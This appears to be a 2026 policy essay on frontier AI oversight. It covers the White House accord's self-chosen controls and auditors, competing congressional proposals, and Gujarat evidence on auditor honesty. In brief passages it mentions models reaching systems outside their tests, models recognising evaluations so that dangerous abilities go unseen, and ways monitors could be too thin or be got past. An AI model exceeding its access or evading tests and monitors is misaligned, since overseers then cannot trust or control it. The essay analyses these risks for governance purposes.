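By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their tests. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord has no compute or revenue threshold, so in practice it covers the companies that signed it.

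The text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calls for "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Each company runs controls that track what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both while it trains them and once they are in use. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
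2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

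The accord resembles management-based regulation, but no regulator enforces it. The companies choose their controls, and the auditor checks whether those controls work as the companies intended. If a developer designs a monitor to read 5% of its AI agents' activity and it reliably does so, the monitor is operating as intended. An auditor who thinks 5% is far too little has no standard in the accord to cite. Illinois's audit duty has the same gap, but a company that breaks the Illinois law can be fined.

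Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

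Supporters of the accord disagreed about its purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it as a path to self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

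The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 each will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will aim to hold its first board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

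Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will check. That could be useful if the auditor points out weak standards before the company adopts them. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be checking some of its own work, one of the conflicts Desai (2026) warns about in *Schellman CEO*. Desai complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from accreditation rules, but the complaint is accurate.

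State law could unintentionally make the accord partly enforceable. If a company includes its promise of an external audit in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California can seek a penalty when the company skips the audit.

### What Congress could do instead

The draft known as the Great American AI Act came out in the same week as the June order. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) attributes it to Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would create a system of licensed independent verifiers, private organisations that check developers. According to Pillsbury, it would also temporarily override certain state AI laws.

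Licensing spares the government from judging every model. Officials would assess perhaps half a dozen verifiers and could withdraw the licence of a bad one. But they would still need to know enough to recognise a bad one, and if developers choose their own verifier, a lenient one will attract more business. The override would also remove some of the states' power over AI developers as soon as the law took effect, while the verifiers would take time to set up.

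In July Obernolte introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan as a co-sponsor. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI (House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan wants a civilian agency to do this, "where it can be seen and questioned". This disagreement with the White House has since sharpened because the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that now runs the accord. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

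*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would leave the most decisions to the government. Officials would define levels of hazard and the safeguards required at each, much as American biology laboratories follow set precautions for each of four biosafety levels. Government-set levels would stop a developer from moving its own threshold when a model is about to cross it. But a laboratory usually knows which germ it has, whereas a model's hazards are harder to identify and can grow when someone finds a better way to prompt it. Anthropic tried to define levels of this kind for its own models and gave up on specifying the higher ones in advance, even though it knew far more about those models than any official does.

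In October Anthropic was also showing lawmakers a draft bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale in SB 53, according to a Politico report quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026). SB 53 sets that scale at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Merchant calls the bill a "bad joke" and remarkably self-serving.

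The bill would give officials a power that SB 53 does not, but the word "imminent" could make that power hard to use. Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people within two years. The expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the bill's figure, yet a court could easily find that a 2% chance is not imminent. The burden of proof would also fall on the government, whereas British offshore rules require the operator to show that its platform is safe.

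| Proposal | What it fixes | Who judges the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Four layers of control, but no level of safety | The company's own team and board, and an auditor it hires | Signed by six companies; voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | A licensing system for verifiers; temporary limits on state law | A licensed private verifier | Discussion draft |
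| FRONTIER Act | Federal oversight, independent evaluation and reporting | A civilian-led federal system | Introduced in the House; not law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The harm that would justify blocking a model | The federal government | Draft shown to lawmakers |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard levels and the safeguards for each | The government, which sets both | Proposal |

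None of these is close to becoming law. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Several of these plans rely on private auditors. The best evidence on whether such auditors tell the truth comes from a 2013 study of factories in India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan.

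The state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor measured pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions and sent the results to the state pollution regulator. Auditors needed official approval, which they could lose for false reporting.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of these for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

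- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and measured the same chimneys and pipes again. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

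The engineers also took measurements at factories under the old system and found that 59% exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Auditors there had reported only 7%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, and some auditors charged so little that they may not have measured anything.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest at the factories that weren't paying them, so it is unlikely that the experiment simply attracted better auditors.

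Pollution also fell, by a modest average of about 0.2 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system. Most of the drop came from the factories that polluted most, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator could fine serious polluters or shut them down.

This is stronger evidence than almost anything else on management-based or threshold-based rules, because factories were assigned to each system at random. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment of auditors might see a much smaller effect.

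Under the accord, as in Gujarat's old system, the company picks and pays its auditor. Gujarat is also a warning about the Great American AI Act, because auditors there had official approval and most still reported what their clients wanted.

### Six clients and a handful of auditors

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy for frontier AI, and it works as well with six companies as with 473. The government could charge developers a fee, as New York will do to fund its oversight, and pay the auditors from it.

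A central fund would not make the auditors fully independent. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it still relies on the company for access and accepts its redactions. An auditor's staff may also hope to work for a developer. A legal right of access would help with the first problem.

Random assignment works less well in a small market. In Gujarat, an auditor had little reason to expect to return to the same factory soon. Suppose only four organisations can audit a frontier developer, and the government draws one at random for each company every year. The chance that an auditor is assigned the same company again within the next three years is 1 − (3/4)^3, or 58%, compared with 7% if there were 40 auditors. An auditor who expects to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, especially if the company also buys other services from it.

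Conflicts of interest shrink the pool further. If two of the four have already advised a company on its safeguards, the draw is between the other two. An auditor also needs months to learn how a developer's systems work, so replacing it every year wastes some of that knowledge. For so few companies, it might work better to have an official choose each auditor for a fixed term of perhaps three years, with no renewal. The company still could not reward a friendly auditor with more work, which is probably the part that mattered most.

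The back-checks are the hardest part to judge. In one way they would be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model, whereas a chimney's emissions change from day to day. A second team could run the same test on that copy with the same token budget, and could also try to get past a monitor that the first auditor had approved.

But much of an AI audit consists of judgements that a second auditor can't check by repeating a measurement. If two auditors disagree about whether a company's controls against insider theft are adequate, neither report is false in the way that a report of 140 is false when the instrument reads 300. Paying auditors for accuracy would be impossible for such judgements, and trying to could be harmful if auditors learned to guess what the second auditor will write.

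The problem in Gujarat was also almost entirely dishonesty. Anyone with the right instrument could measure soot, and most of the auditors who reported false numbers could have reported true ones. An AI auditor can be completely honest and still miss a dangerous ability, because the model recognised the test or nobody thought to look. Better incentives will not fix that, but they would still be worth having, since an auditor who is uncertain and paid by the company will tend to resolve the doubt in the company's favour.

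Finally, honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished factories that exceeded a numerical limit. Under the accord, however, an honest and alarming report goes to a committee of the company's board.

An industry body could do some of these jobs without waiting for Congress. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body to test models before release. An industry body could collect fees from every member and assign the auditors. Because its members would be the companies under audit, it too would need a government supervisor.

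### Beginning with principles

Under all of these plans, someone has to decide how specific the requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung, Carlier, Koessler and Garfinkel, 2024) distinguishes principles, which state an aim, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, from rules, which state what to do, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities with a named protocol. Most real requirements fall between the two.

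Choosing between principles and specific rules involves much the same trade-offs as choosing between management-based and prescriptive rules. Principles also leave companies less sure of what is legal. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, having regulators closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's capacity. The requirements should probably become more specific over time.

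For example, a law might begin by requiring developers to protect model weights from theft. One company might limit how much data can leave its servers in a day, another might require two employees to approve any access, and a third might rely mostly on staff training. After a few years of inspections and attempted break-ins, officials might find that the first two measures work and that training alone doesn't. They could write that into guidance, and later into a binding rule. Schuett and colleagues accept that the right level of detail varies between requirements, so some could be specific from the start, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, which doesn't take years of experience to set.

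The recommendation depends on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. All three still seem true in 2026. But developers can be best placed to improve safety without wanting to, and the more a company benefits from its discretion, the harder it will lobby against the later rules. Those rules might also write the habits of today's largest companies into law and make it harder for new ones to compete.

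The main difficulty is that this approach needs the regulator's best staff at the start, when the regulator has the least experience. As with offshore safety cases, inspectors cannot rely on a checklist. They have to judge an unfamiliar system and defend that judgement against the engineers who built it. The accord gives the companies principles but no regulator to oversee how they apply them.

A second Gujarat experiment suggests how much officials' judgement can matter. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at some factories but chose the extra visits at random. Compliance barely improved, apparently because officials were already better than chance at finding the worst polluters when they could choose which factories to visit.

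Trump argued for self-policing by telling reporters that AI models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into" them. That complexity is at least as good a reason to hire people who can examine the models. OpenAI argues in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that the federal government has advantages no company can match, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in cybersecurity and weapons. The government does have that expertise, but someone who knows how a nerve agent works may not know whether a company's monitoring software would catch a model that was helping to make one.

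The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, that its apparent list of duties is really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Before an audit can happen, for instance, someone must decide what auditors should check and who is competent to do it. Pre-release testing is probably the most practical way for the government to gain that competence before a law passes, because CAISI's staff can learn by examining models from several companies. They would learn faster if outside researchers could see and criticise the framework.
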